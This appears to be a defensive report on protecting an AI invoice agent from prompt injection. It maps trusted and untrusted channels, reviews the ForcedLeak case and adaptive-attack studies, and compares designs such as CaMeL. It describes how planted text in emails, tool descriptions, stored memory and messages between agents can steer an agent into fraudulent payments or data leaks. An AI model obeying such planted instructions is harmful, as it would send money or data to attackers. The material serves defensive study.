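Running the model costs less than checking its results. Shrout (2026), testing for the analyst firm Signal65, measured a cost of $2.46 per correct task for Claude Fable 5.1, and Toloka's figures for other models run up to $7.22 per task. At those prices, 3,000 trials cost roughly $7,000 to $22,000, though reading an invoice may well cost less than the tasks they tested. Checking 3,000 results at five minutes each takes 250 hours of someone's time, unless the right answers are already on file and a program can compare them.

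The company may have to pay for these trials again whenever the model changes. Princeton's submission recommends retesting at regular intervals because each update can alter an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. On the general-assistant tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Three thousand clean trials support the 1 in 1,000 figure only for the model, harness, instructions and mix of bills tested. After an update, they still give a reason for optimism about the new model.

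Other changes can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. OpenAI notes that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write data, and recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them. The new actions also need a row in the inventory before the agent can use them.

A full repeat for every update would be impractical, so a company can keep a fixed set of about 300 varied bills, run the old and new versions on it, and restrict the new version to drafting payments until it has matched the old one. Running the old version twice first shows how much the results vary by chance. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports two rounds of repeated tests on the same Claude Sonnet model with the same settings. Results varied between runs on 25% of tasks in one round and on 46% in the other, which used a subset of the same tasks. A company that ran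 each version only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for the effect of the update.

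## Assuming that what the agent reads may be hostile

A company can learn from ordinary bills how often its agent goes wrong by chance, but an attacker who finds one wording that makes the agent misbehave can put it in every email. A failure too rare to appear in 3,000 trials can then become common. A company that commits to treating inputs as hostile therefore starts by considering anything outsiders could send, not only what they usually send. It marks every channel into the agent as trusted or untrusted, then traces each untrusted channel to the actions it could influence.

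### Who can write to each channel

A channel deserves trust if everyone who can write to it is entitled to instruct the agent. Where the company stores the text doesn't matter. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a submission to the US government from a Washington think tank, treat every input channel as potentially untrusted, including databases, saved files and other agents. For the invoice agent, the map might look like this:

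| Channel | Who can write to it | Mark | What it could influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Finance managers, after a review | Trusted | Everything, by design |
| A clerk's request | Accounts staff | Trusted, except for text the clerk pastes in | The current task |
| Emails, PDFs and scans | Anyone who has the address | Untrusted | Payments, bank details, replies, "paid" entries |
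| Vendor records | Staff, and suppliers through a sign-up form | Untrusted wherever a supplier typed the text | Which supplier the agent matches, and which account it pays |
| Purchase orders | Purchasing staff | Trusted, if suppliers cannot add comments | The amount the agent accepts |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | Trusted only in the version the company reviewed | Which tool the agent picks and what it sends there |
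| Tool results | Whoever wrote the underlying data | The same as that data | The agent's next step |
| Stored memory | The agent, after reading any of the above | Untrusted until a person checks the entry | Every later task |
| Messages from the stock-ordering agent | That agent, and anyone who can mislead it | Untrusted | What the agent believes has arrived |

Some channels need a separate mark for each field. The payment system's confirmation, for example, contains a status code that the bank's software sets and a reference line that a stranger may have typed. Even the trusted rows should be treated with some suspicion. Hayum and colleagues point out that careless employees paste unchecked text into files their agents read, and an accounts clerk does much the same by forwarding a supplier's email with the words "please deal with this".

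Since the model reads everything as one sequence, the tracing starts from the assumption that every untrusted channel can influence every action the agent can take. As with the inventory of actions, only an enforced control justifies crossing out a connection. In the invoice agent, the connection that could lose the most money runs from a supplier's email to the vendor's bank details and then to the next payment. Another runs from the same email to a false "paid" entry and then to the stock-ordering agent, so the harm occurs in a department that never saw the email.

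The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes a quick check that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". An agent is especially exposed to data theft if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The invoice agent meets all three conditions if it can answer a supplier's email.

### Poisoned memory, tools and messages

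An injection in an email can do harm after the agent has processed the email. Suppose the agent keeps notes on suppliers so that it doesn't have to work out their habits each month. In March it reads a message claiming that a supplier now collects its money through another firm, and it saves a one-line note. In June it reads the note without the email. The agent wrote the note in its own words, so any suspicious wording is gone and a filter for attacks would not flag it.

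This is memory poisoning. Hayum and colleagues note that any writable storage the agent later reads can carry an attack forward for as long as the storage lasts. A sensible remedy is to save each note with its origin and give it the lowest mark of anything the agent had read when writing it. A clerk can then confirm the few notes that affect payments. Notes also need expiry dates, since otherwise one malicious email could influence the agent for years.

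Tools create a similar problem because the model reads their descriptions before deciding which to use. An instruction in a description to send the full vendor record with every currency conversion would look like technical documentation. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compromised tool is both a malicious program and a route for prompt injection, because its results go straight into the model's context. O'Reilly reports that researchers have found hundreds of malicious third-party extensions for agents. Some developers respond by offering directories of vetted tools and testing anything else in a sandbox. The company should also keep a copy of each description it has reviewed and hold back any update that changes the text, since a tool can become malicious after it has been approved.

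Messages from other agents can spread an attack further. Hayum and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers planted an attack in one agent's memory, and random one-to-one conversations spread it to a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. They acknowledge that real networks are less uniform, so the result doesn't predict how fast an attack would spread in practice. It does show why the stock-ordering agent's messages shouldn't be trusted just because the company owns that agent.

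### ForcedLeak

The Agentforce case described earlier, which its discoverers at Noma named ForcedLeak, came from a mistake in this kind of map. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature creates forms that outsiders, such as conference visitors, fill in to ask about a product. Collecting this text and storing it in the customer database was normal. The mistake was to let an agent with access to other customers' records read the text as though it were the company's own data, when moving it from a public form to an internal database had not made it any more trustworthy.

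The lapsed domain on Salesforce's approved list, which gave the data a way out, was a similar mistake. The list recorded only the domain's name, but Salesforce had trusted whoever owned the domain when it was listed. Both mistakes were mundane, and an ordinary review of the form, the database or the list could have missed the combination.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma notified Salesforce of the flaw on 28 July 2025, that it scored 9.4 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, and that it affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had re-secured the expired domain and begun to stop agents from sending data to untrusted addresses. The flaw was made public on 25 September. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes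 how attackers could have stolen data, but does not report that any did.

Both repairs limited where data could be sent, but did not make the model any better at recognising a stranger's instructions. That is probably why customers were also advised to search their existing enquiries for unusual submissions, which might still contain planted instructions. A company with an invoice agent should likewise search existing entries in the free-text fields of its supplier sign-up form before connecting the agent to them.

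### Training, classifiers and markers

Developers can train a model not to follow hostile text it reads. One method teaches the model to rank instructions by source, so that the company's standing instructions outrank a user's request and a tool result has no authority. The training presents conflicts between these sources and rewards the model for obeying the higher-ranked one. Some developers also train the model against attacks that another model invents, which supplies new examples as the defended model improves.

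A classifier is a separate, often small, model that flags likely attacks in the incoming text, the agent's output or the main model's internal activity. Marking adds special tokens to the text or transforms untrusted passages so that the model can identify where they came from, without changing the model itself. These methods work together. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* describes combining training, classifiers and safeguards elsewhere in the system to make attacks harder and more expensive.

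To test a trained model, researchers give an agent a legitimate task, plant an attack in something it will read, and count how often it carries out the attacker's action. They test marking by running the same attacks with and without the markers. Testing a classifier also requires measuring the share of harmless text it blocks, because a filter that blocked every email would catch every attack.

Test results depend heavily on who writes the attacks. A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker studies the defence, watches what happens and tries again. In US government tests of agent hijacking in early 2025, existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time and new ones 81%.

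*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how misleading static tests had become. The researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get around a model's rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success close to zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Success rose from about 1% in a static test to over 95% against a defence that marks untrusted text, and from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist injection. Attacks got past three of the four classifiers more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

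The conditions in that study favoured the attackers, who had large computing budgets and received a confidence score from the classifiers after every attempt. A fraudster emailing invoices would not receive those scores. But more than 500 people also attacked the defences by hand, and on a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, which seems right, as long as nobody relies on them to stop a determined attacker.

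### What the recent tests found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of whole models, a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models over three weeks. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user. In one, the attack makes an email assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance, which seemed to depend more on how its developer trained it.

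Attacks succeeded in a much larger share of scenarios than of individual attempts. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They also ran most models without extended reasoning, which may have made those models easier to fool.

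Models released since then resist attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5, in which attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By the rule used earlier for runs without a failure, 129 scenarios without a successful attack are still consistent with a true attack success rate of about 2.3%.

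*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the strongest recent evidence against calling the problem solved. It uses 100 scenarios in which an attacker plants text to make an agent call a tool unrelated to its task. In one, the agent is booking a tutoring session and the attacker wants it to log somebody's blood pressure. The attacker's goal is deliberately harmless, so the model can't resist just by noticing that the action is dangerous. This makes the scenarios a good match for the invoice case, because a fraudulent payment looks like any other payment.

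Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario in eight teams, sharing notes and copying the best attempts. They had up to 320 tries in total. The researchers switched off Google's classifiers and other defences outside the model, so the table shows how well the models resisted the attacks on their own.

| Target model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Strongest attacker, all tries |
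|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks far better than the three open-weight models in the bottom rows, even though those models do well on ability tests. If a company switches its invoice agent to one of them to save money, the agent could lose most of its resistance without the company seeing any change in how well it reads bills.

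Other results from autumn 2026 vary with the method. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted attacks in synthetic compliance documents, which succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and more than 83% against three small open-weight models. Four types of attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 between 0% and 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have succeeded much more often than the average. *INFUSE* (2026) found an average attack success rate of 19.6% when an AI model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed checks did. A figure like "2%" therefore means little without the type of attack, the number of attempts and how success was judged.

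### Why a low rate is not enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 500 attempts, an attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once if p is 1%, and about a 39% chance if p is 0.1%. For a 50% chance, the attacker needs 69 attempts at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. An attacker therefore needs about ten times as many emails to fool a model that is ten times harder to fool, and emails are nearly free.

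Real attempts aren't independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's measurements for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that rate after eight. Some scenarios were probably easy to break and others very hard, so repeating the attack mostly helped with those in between. Safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so the setting mattered more than the safeguards.

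Attackers who learn do better than the formula predicts, because it assumes a constant success rate per try. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the swarm broke 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries and 34 within 320, rather than the 26 or so expected at a constant rate. With so few scenarios, some of that gap may be chance, but another comparison by Kurakin and colleagues is stronger evidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when the attacking agents started without saved strategies, and in only 5% when they could save what had worked and use it on the next scenario.

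A fraudster writing to a real accounts department gets less feedback, often only whether the money arrives, but can make up for some of this by practising elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 against every other model, and they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker could therefore develop a message privately against a strong model, then send it once to each of many companies.

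The company can also limit the number of attempts. If a classifier flags a sender's fifth email and a clerk blocks the sender, the attacker can't send a five-hundredth from that address. So even a classifier that misses many attacks is worth having, although a patient attacker can change addresses. The company shouldn't expect the agent to report attacks, because explicit refusals made up at most 1.0% of any model's runs in *INFUSE*.

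### What better models change

A more resistant model protects an agent from weaker attackers. Gemini 4 Argon held out for 150 tries in all 100 scenarios when the attackers ran on older Gemini Flash models. But attackers running on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, already succeeded against Argon in about 3% of scenarios. Because criminals get better models too, resistance measured today is a poor guide to how well a model will withstand an attack next year. Kurakin and colleagues therefore conclude that training should not be the only defence.

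Ranking instructions by source cannot stop an agent from acting on false information. A forged bill with a plausible order number and the fraudster's account on it contains no instruction for the agent to reject, and an agent that pays it is following the company's own orders. A false notice that a supplier has changed banks can work the same way, since honest suppliers send such notices too. Someone has to check the claim against a source the sender doesn't control, for instance by calling the number already on file.

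A company can therefore reasonably use models' resistance to attack to decide which one reads its mail, but not to decide whether that model may release money without a check. The next layer of defense is to separate the agent's plan from the data it reads, which can prevent an email from determining the agent's action even when the model is fooled.

### What these defences cost

Suppose the company receives 5,000 emails a month, of which five are attacks, and its classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. Each month it will hold back about 50 honest emails and four or five hostile ones. At three minutes each, a clerk can check them in under three hours, which is reasonable. At a 5% false alarm rate, checking them will take nearly 13 hours, and some suppliers will be paid late. Nasr and colleagues found that the classifiers they tested raised more false alarms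 than other defences, and that catching subtler attacks would mean many more. In an accounts mailbox, many of the false alarms would probably be honest changes of bank details, which a person ought to check anyway.

Extra checks also take time and computation. If a bill takes ten tool calls, a classifier that reads every result runs ten times. One defence in the October 2025 study, called MELON, runs the whole agent twice, with a different request the second time, and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. This roughly doubles the computation. Attackers still beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% when they did.

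Retesting may be the largest cost, because both the model and the attacks keep changing. Repeating Google DeepMind's test on one model could take 32,000 runs. Google pays to search continually for new attacks and to have specialist teams try them on its office products, but an ordinary company won't. Nor can it easily get the best attack tools, since most researchers keep theirs private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues know of only one open adaptive attack tool that others can reproduce. It broke 2 of 80 scenarios on an older Gemini model with Google's outside defences switched on, while their own attack broke 6 within 25 tries. A company that relied on the open tool would therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

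The company would do better to rely on published tests for the model's general resistance and put its own effort into the map. After each update, it can plant twenty or so attacks in emails, vendor notes and saved memory, and check that the markers are still in place, the classifier still runs and the blocked actions stay blocked. Twenty trials are too few to establish a rate of 1%, but they can show that somebody has connected a new form to the agent. The company will be tempted to stop testing after a quiet year, and O'Reilly warns that each uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer.

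## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

Designs that limit what a fooled model can do follow a principle from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). Once an agent has read untrusted content, it must be impossible for that content to trigger an action with harmful side effects. OpenAI's list of commitments contains a similar rule.

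The principle covers what the agent writes as well as the tools it calls. A reply can contain a link that sends supplier prices to an outsider when a clerk clicks it, and a saved note can mislead the agent a month later.

Designers usually keep an invoice agent useful under this principle by having one part of the system read the bill without being able to act, while a separate part that hasn't read it takes the actions.

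### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to do this, each of which gives up some of the agent's flexibility.

In the action-selector pattern, the model receives a request and picks from a list of actions the developer wrote in advance, but it never receives the results. When a clerk types "what do we owe Brandt Paper?", the model selects the open-balance report and fills in the supplier's name, and the software shows the report directly to the clerk. Instructions hidden in a bill have no effect because no bill reaches the model, but this also means the agent can't match a bill to an order.

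In plan-then-execute, the model sees tool results only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email that one address. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't change the recipient or add another call. This works well only if the planned calls are narrow. If a file assistant's plan is to search for files and move them, malicious text can still get it to move sensitive ones to a public drive. The agent also can't respond to surprises, such as a missing purchase order, unless the plan allowed for them.

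The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools that could do harm and must answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. Ordinary code then combines the answers, or software checks their form and a second model combines them. One of the paper's examples is an agent that looks for this month's invoices in a set of files and emails them to the accounts department. Instructions in a malicious file can make the model count it as an invoice, but an attacker could do the same with a fake invoice. The malicious file can't affect how the agent treats the other files. With this pattern, the agent can no longer read two documents together, for example to judge whether a credit note settles a complaint in an earlier email.

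*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, such as $AMOUNT, and ordinary software fills in the value when the tool runs. Text in an email therefore can't choose a tool, although it can still cause the quarantined model to return a wrong amount. The privileged model also can't react to untrusted text, because it never reads it. If an email attachment is a legal notice, the agent can respond to that only if someone thought to have the quarantined model check for one.

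Code-then-execute extends this by having the privileged model write a whole program, with conditions and loops, before anything reads the untrusted data. The program can handle more complicated tasks than a list of calls can, and other software can inspect it and track the data passing through it. However, the model can't rethink its approach halfway through.

Context minimisation is mainly a defence against a hostile user. The model turns the user's request into something narrow, such as a database query, and the software deletes the original request before the model writes its answer. A car buyer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a discount gets a quote based only on the offers in the database. The invoice company could use this on a web page where suppliers ask when they will be paid. The answers would be somewhat stiff, since the model couldn't see details of the question that didn't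 fit into the query.

Several of these patterns restrict the form of an answer, and the restriction has to be tight. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing on only formal descriptions of outside code, with method names of up to 30 characters. In a blog post named after the paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) suspects that a creative attacker could fit a harmful instruction into 30 characters. A number or a choice from a fixed list leaves much less room for one.

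### Tracing an invoice through CaMeL

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025), which fixes a gap in the dual-model pattern. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the gap with an example. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from.

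Suppose a clerk opens an email and types "pay the attached invoice". The planning model sees that sentence and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, which might look like this:

```
bill    = read_attachment(current_email)
details = ask_quarantined_model("supplier, order number, amount", bill)
vendor  = find_vendor(details.supplier)
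order   = find_order(details.order_number)
if order.vendor == vendor.id and order.amount == details.amount:
    pay(account=vendor.account, amount=order.amount)
else:
    refer_to_clerk(bill)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. On the second line it gives the bill to the quarantined model, which must return the three requested values. A hidden sentence about new bank details may mislead this model, but at worst the model will return a wrong supplier, order number or amount. The vendor record doesn't change because no line of the program edits it.

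The interpreter tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes the tags as recording a value's sources and who may read it. A value computed from the bill inherits the bill's tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their tags to a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call. For payments, the policy might require that the account come from the vendor records and the amount from the purchase order.

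The policy matters most when the planning model writes a careless program. If the program paid the account printed on the bill, the tag would show that the account number came from an email, and the interpreter would block the payment or prompt the clerk.

The policy is hard to write because legitimate payments also depend on untrusted text. In the program above, the account comes from the company's own records, but the bill determines which vendor the program looks up and whether it pays. A policy that blocked every payment influenced by a bill would block all of them. The company has to let a bill select a registered vendor and an open order, but not supply an account or an amount. A forged bill could still make the program pay the real supplier for a real order before the goods arrive, but that is much less serious than paying a thief.

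### The exact guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the control-flow integrity that CaMeL provides: the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan is a program, so untrusted data can influence which branch runs but can't add a new one. CaMeL also applies its policies to every tool call. It does not guarantee that the values it processes are true or that the policies are sensible.

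The guarantee holds only if the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, because the planning model reads both. If a clerk pastes a supplier's text into the request, the guarantee no longer holds. *SPA* (2026) describes a related system, ACE, that partly solves the problem for tool descriptions. ACE's planner writes its plan using generic tools, and a later stage matches these to the installed ones, so a malicious description can't influence the plan.

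The interpreter also has to track values correctly, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports several cases where CaMeL's does not. In one, a flag starts as "rich" and a branch changes it only if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL tags the flag only when that branch runs, so a rich customer's flag stays untagged even though it reveals that the balance is not low. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter, and each failure can leak one bit of a secret. Inserting an untrusted value into longer text could also make the value count as trusted. These are faults in the software and can be repaired, but they show that someone still has to check the code of a system that is "secure by design".

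### What it costs in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel, plus planted attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with their own run of an unprotected agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. The table adds later reruns by other groups.

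| Test | Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 0% (57.7% without CaMeL) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% (CaMeL with its policies off) | 37.5% | None in 231 completed runs |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, work split among several agents, policies off | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% (also 0% without CaMeL) |
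| Peters-Gill and colleagues, same test | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 0.5% (36.1% without CaMeL) |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports another rerun, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system, a rival that keeps the usual agent loop, completed 59 of those tasks but let a few attacks through.

These numbers reflect two separate losses. The first comes from planning without seeing the data, and better models seem to reduce it. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-4.1 lost 40 points and GPT-5.5 lost 13. Claude Fable 5 lost about 7, though only on the 45 tasks it didn't refuse. But the trend is inconsistent. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 lost 21 points while GPT-5.5 lost 5.

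The second drawback is that policies block legitimate work, and a better model may not help with that. With policies on, GPT-5.2 and the weaker MiMo-v2.5 both completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, which suggests that the policies set the limit. The evidence is thin because there were only 16 different tasks, but the result has a plausible explanation. Many tasks require an action based on untrusted data, which a strict policy must refuse. The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, but in a real company a clerk could approve the payment, so some of the blocked tasks would still get done, at the expense of clerks' time.

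Small models do much worse with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open models, most of them small enough to run locally. CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks, but agents using it completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, against 59.4% for unprotected agents, and used 93,700 tokens per task instead of 28,000. One model failed to produce a working program 68% of the time. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the overhead to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

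The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because AgentDojo's standard attacks are easy to stop. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got 0% with a simple filter, a model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions, while still completing 74% of tasks. When they adapted their attacks to the filter, 30% succeeded on the Slack tasks. That seriously weakens the case for the filter, which rests only on test results. CaMeL's claim rests mainly on its design, and the benchmark mainly checks that the software works. Even that check is partial, since Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 banking attacks needed a tool call that would never appear in the program for the user's task. Planning in advance generally stops those, so only the other 47 really test the tracking and the policies.

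### Several agents working together

A group of agents can be vulnerable even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searches a database of job applicants, another sends messages, and an orchestrator directs both. They planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the text as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the orchestrator then put a summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user, planned an extra email and sent the data out.

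The researchers call this boundary laundering, because the text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They show that it is possible in almost any such hierarchy if one tool returns untrusted data. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The message contains instructions and must not depend on the output of any tool. The variables carry the data and its tags, and the receiving agent's planner has no access to their contents. The interpreter enforces the separation.

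Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering caused all of the successes against agents with their own CaMeL. The extra protection didn't lower Fable 5's completion rate on the tasks it didn't refuse, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 73.2% to 66.0% and GPT-4.1's from 38.1% to 24.7%.

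The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent has a single parent. The invoice agent and the stock-ordering agent don't fit, since they communicate through a shared list of paid bills. The company could still apply the same principle by labeling each "paid" entry with its origin and having the stock-ordering agent's software ignore entries based only on a supplier's email.

### Other designs from 2026

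Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language whose tracking rules they proved correct with the proof checker Lean. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies on, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. Much of the agent's flexibility comes from endorsement, which lets its planner mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable before the agent reads any data. Without endorsement, completion with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%. Each endorsement is visible in the program, so an auditor can review it, but nothing stops the planner from endorsing too much.

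Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach with CapLite, which lets the model decide as little as possible. Before any tool result arrives, the planner commits to every action that changes something. Ordinary code then checks that each recipient, amount or destination appears exactly in the user's request, and otherwise asks the user. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the unprotected agent. It completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, partly because the researchers left all of CapLite's questions unanswered and counted those tasks as failures. "Pay the attached invoice" states neither the payee nor the amount, so CapLite would ask the clerk about both. These questions slow the work, but the company may want them for large payments.

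Some agents work by looking at a screen and clicking, as an invoice agent would have to do with an old accounting program. For these agents, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write branches for whatever the screen might show. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and token use rose by a factor of 1.88. The paper reports keeping up to 57% of large models' original performance when a task counts as done if any of five attempts succeeds. On single attempts the figure was 28%, which is more relevant to an agent that gets one chance to pay a bill.

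### Wrong values inside permitted actions

All of these designs leave an attacker some influence over the values in a permitted action. In six of their ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues name a weakness that remains in the most secure design that still does the job. A hostile résumé can make the quarantined model report extra years of experience, and a hostile product review can claim every good quality on the list. The other four are assistants for files, databases, email and medication leaflets. For two more cases, a customer service chatbot and a coding agent, they say only that the design is presumably safe or that an attack is unlikely to work. They name no weakness for the medical diagnosis chatbot or the booking assistant, though the booking assistant seems to have one, since a hotel's description could mislead the model that rates the hotel.

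Many of these weaknesses are tolerable because the attacker gains little. A review that manipulates the model affects only its own product, and a glowing fake review would have had the same effect. That limit doesn't help with a bill, because the attacker needs to affect only that bill.

In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the task was to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from what the system defends against. It is the central case for an invoice agent, since "pay the attached invoice" is almost the same task. Separation protects the company only if the payee and the amount come from records that the sender can't change. A bill without a purchase order, such as a water bill, may have no such record of the amount, so a person has to judge whether the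 amount is right.

A value can also be wrong without an attack. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can take a value from a trusted source and use it in the wrong place. The invoice agent might take a similarly named supplier's account from the company's own vendor records and pay it, and every tag would still be correct. The paper proposes checking each important value against what the user intended as well as checking where it came from.

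A related problem is that untrusted content can influence which branch of a plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. On a screen, a fake button can lead the agent down a path that the plan allows but the user wouldn't want. Policies help little there, because a click has no fixed meaning to check. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes attaching limits to each branch, such as the web addresses it may contact. For invoices, the equivalent is to check what every branch can do, including those for unusual cases. If the plan has a branch that updates the record when a supplier changes banks, a false notice is enough to trigger it.

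### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who get too many approval requests will start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through himself.

Xu and colleagues tested three systems that rely on the agent's own model to write policies or do similar work. One, Progent, has the model write a policy for each request. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models, and the policies also blocked at least a quarter of the changes that the agents attempted under attack. Larger models did not do better. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models followed planted instructions more readily and their policies didn't offset this.

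An invoice agent has few tools that change anything, so people can write its policies by hand. The inventory of actions already lists what these tools can do, and each action that changes something needs a rule about where its important values may come from. A finance manager who knows how the company pays its bills should check the rules, because a programmer may not know that some suppliers are paid through another firm. The company also has to review the rules whenever a tool changes.

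### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Separating instructions from data works badly when the agent can't know what to do until it has read the data. A supplier may email that it split an order into three deliveries, that one arrived damaged, and that the attached bill covers the other two. An ordinary agent would look up the deliveries and ask the warehouse. A planner that hasn't read the email would have to foresee all of this. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) identifies this as the approach's main limit, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it caused most of the failures on ordinary tasks in their tests.

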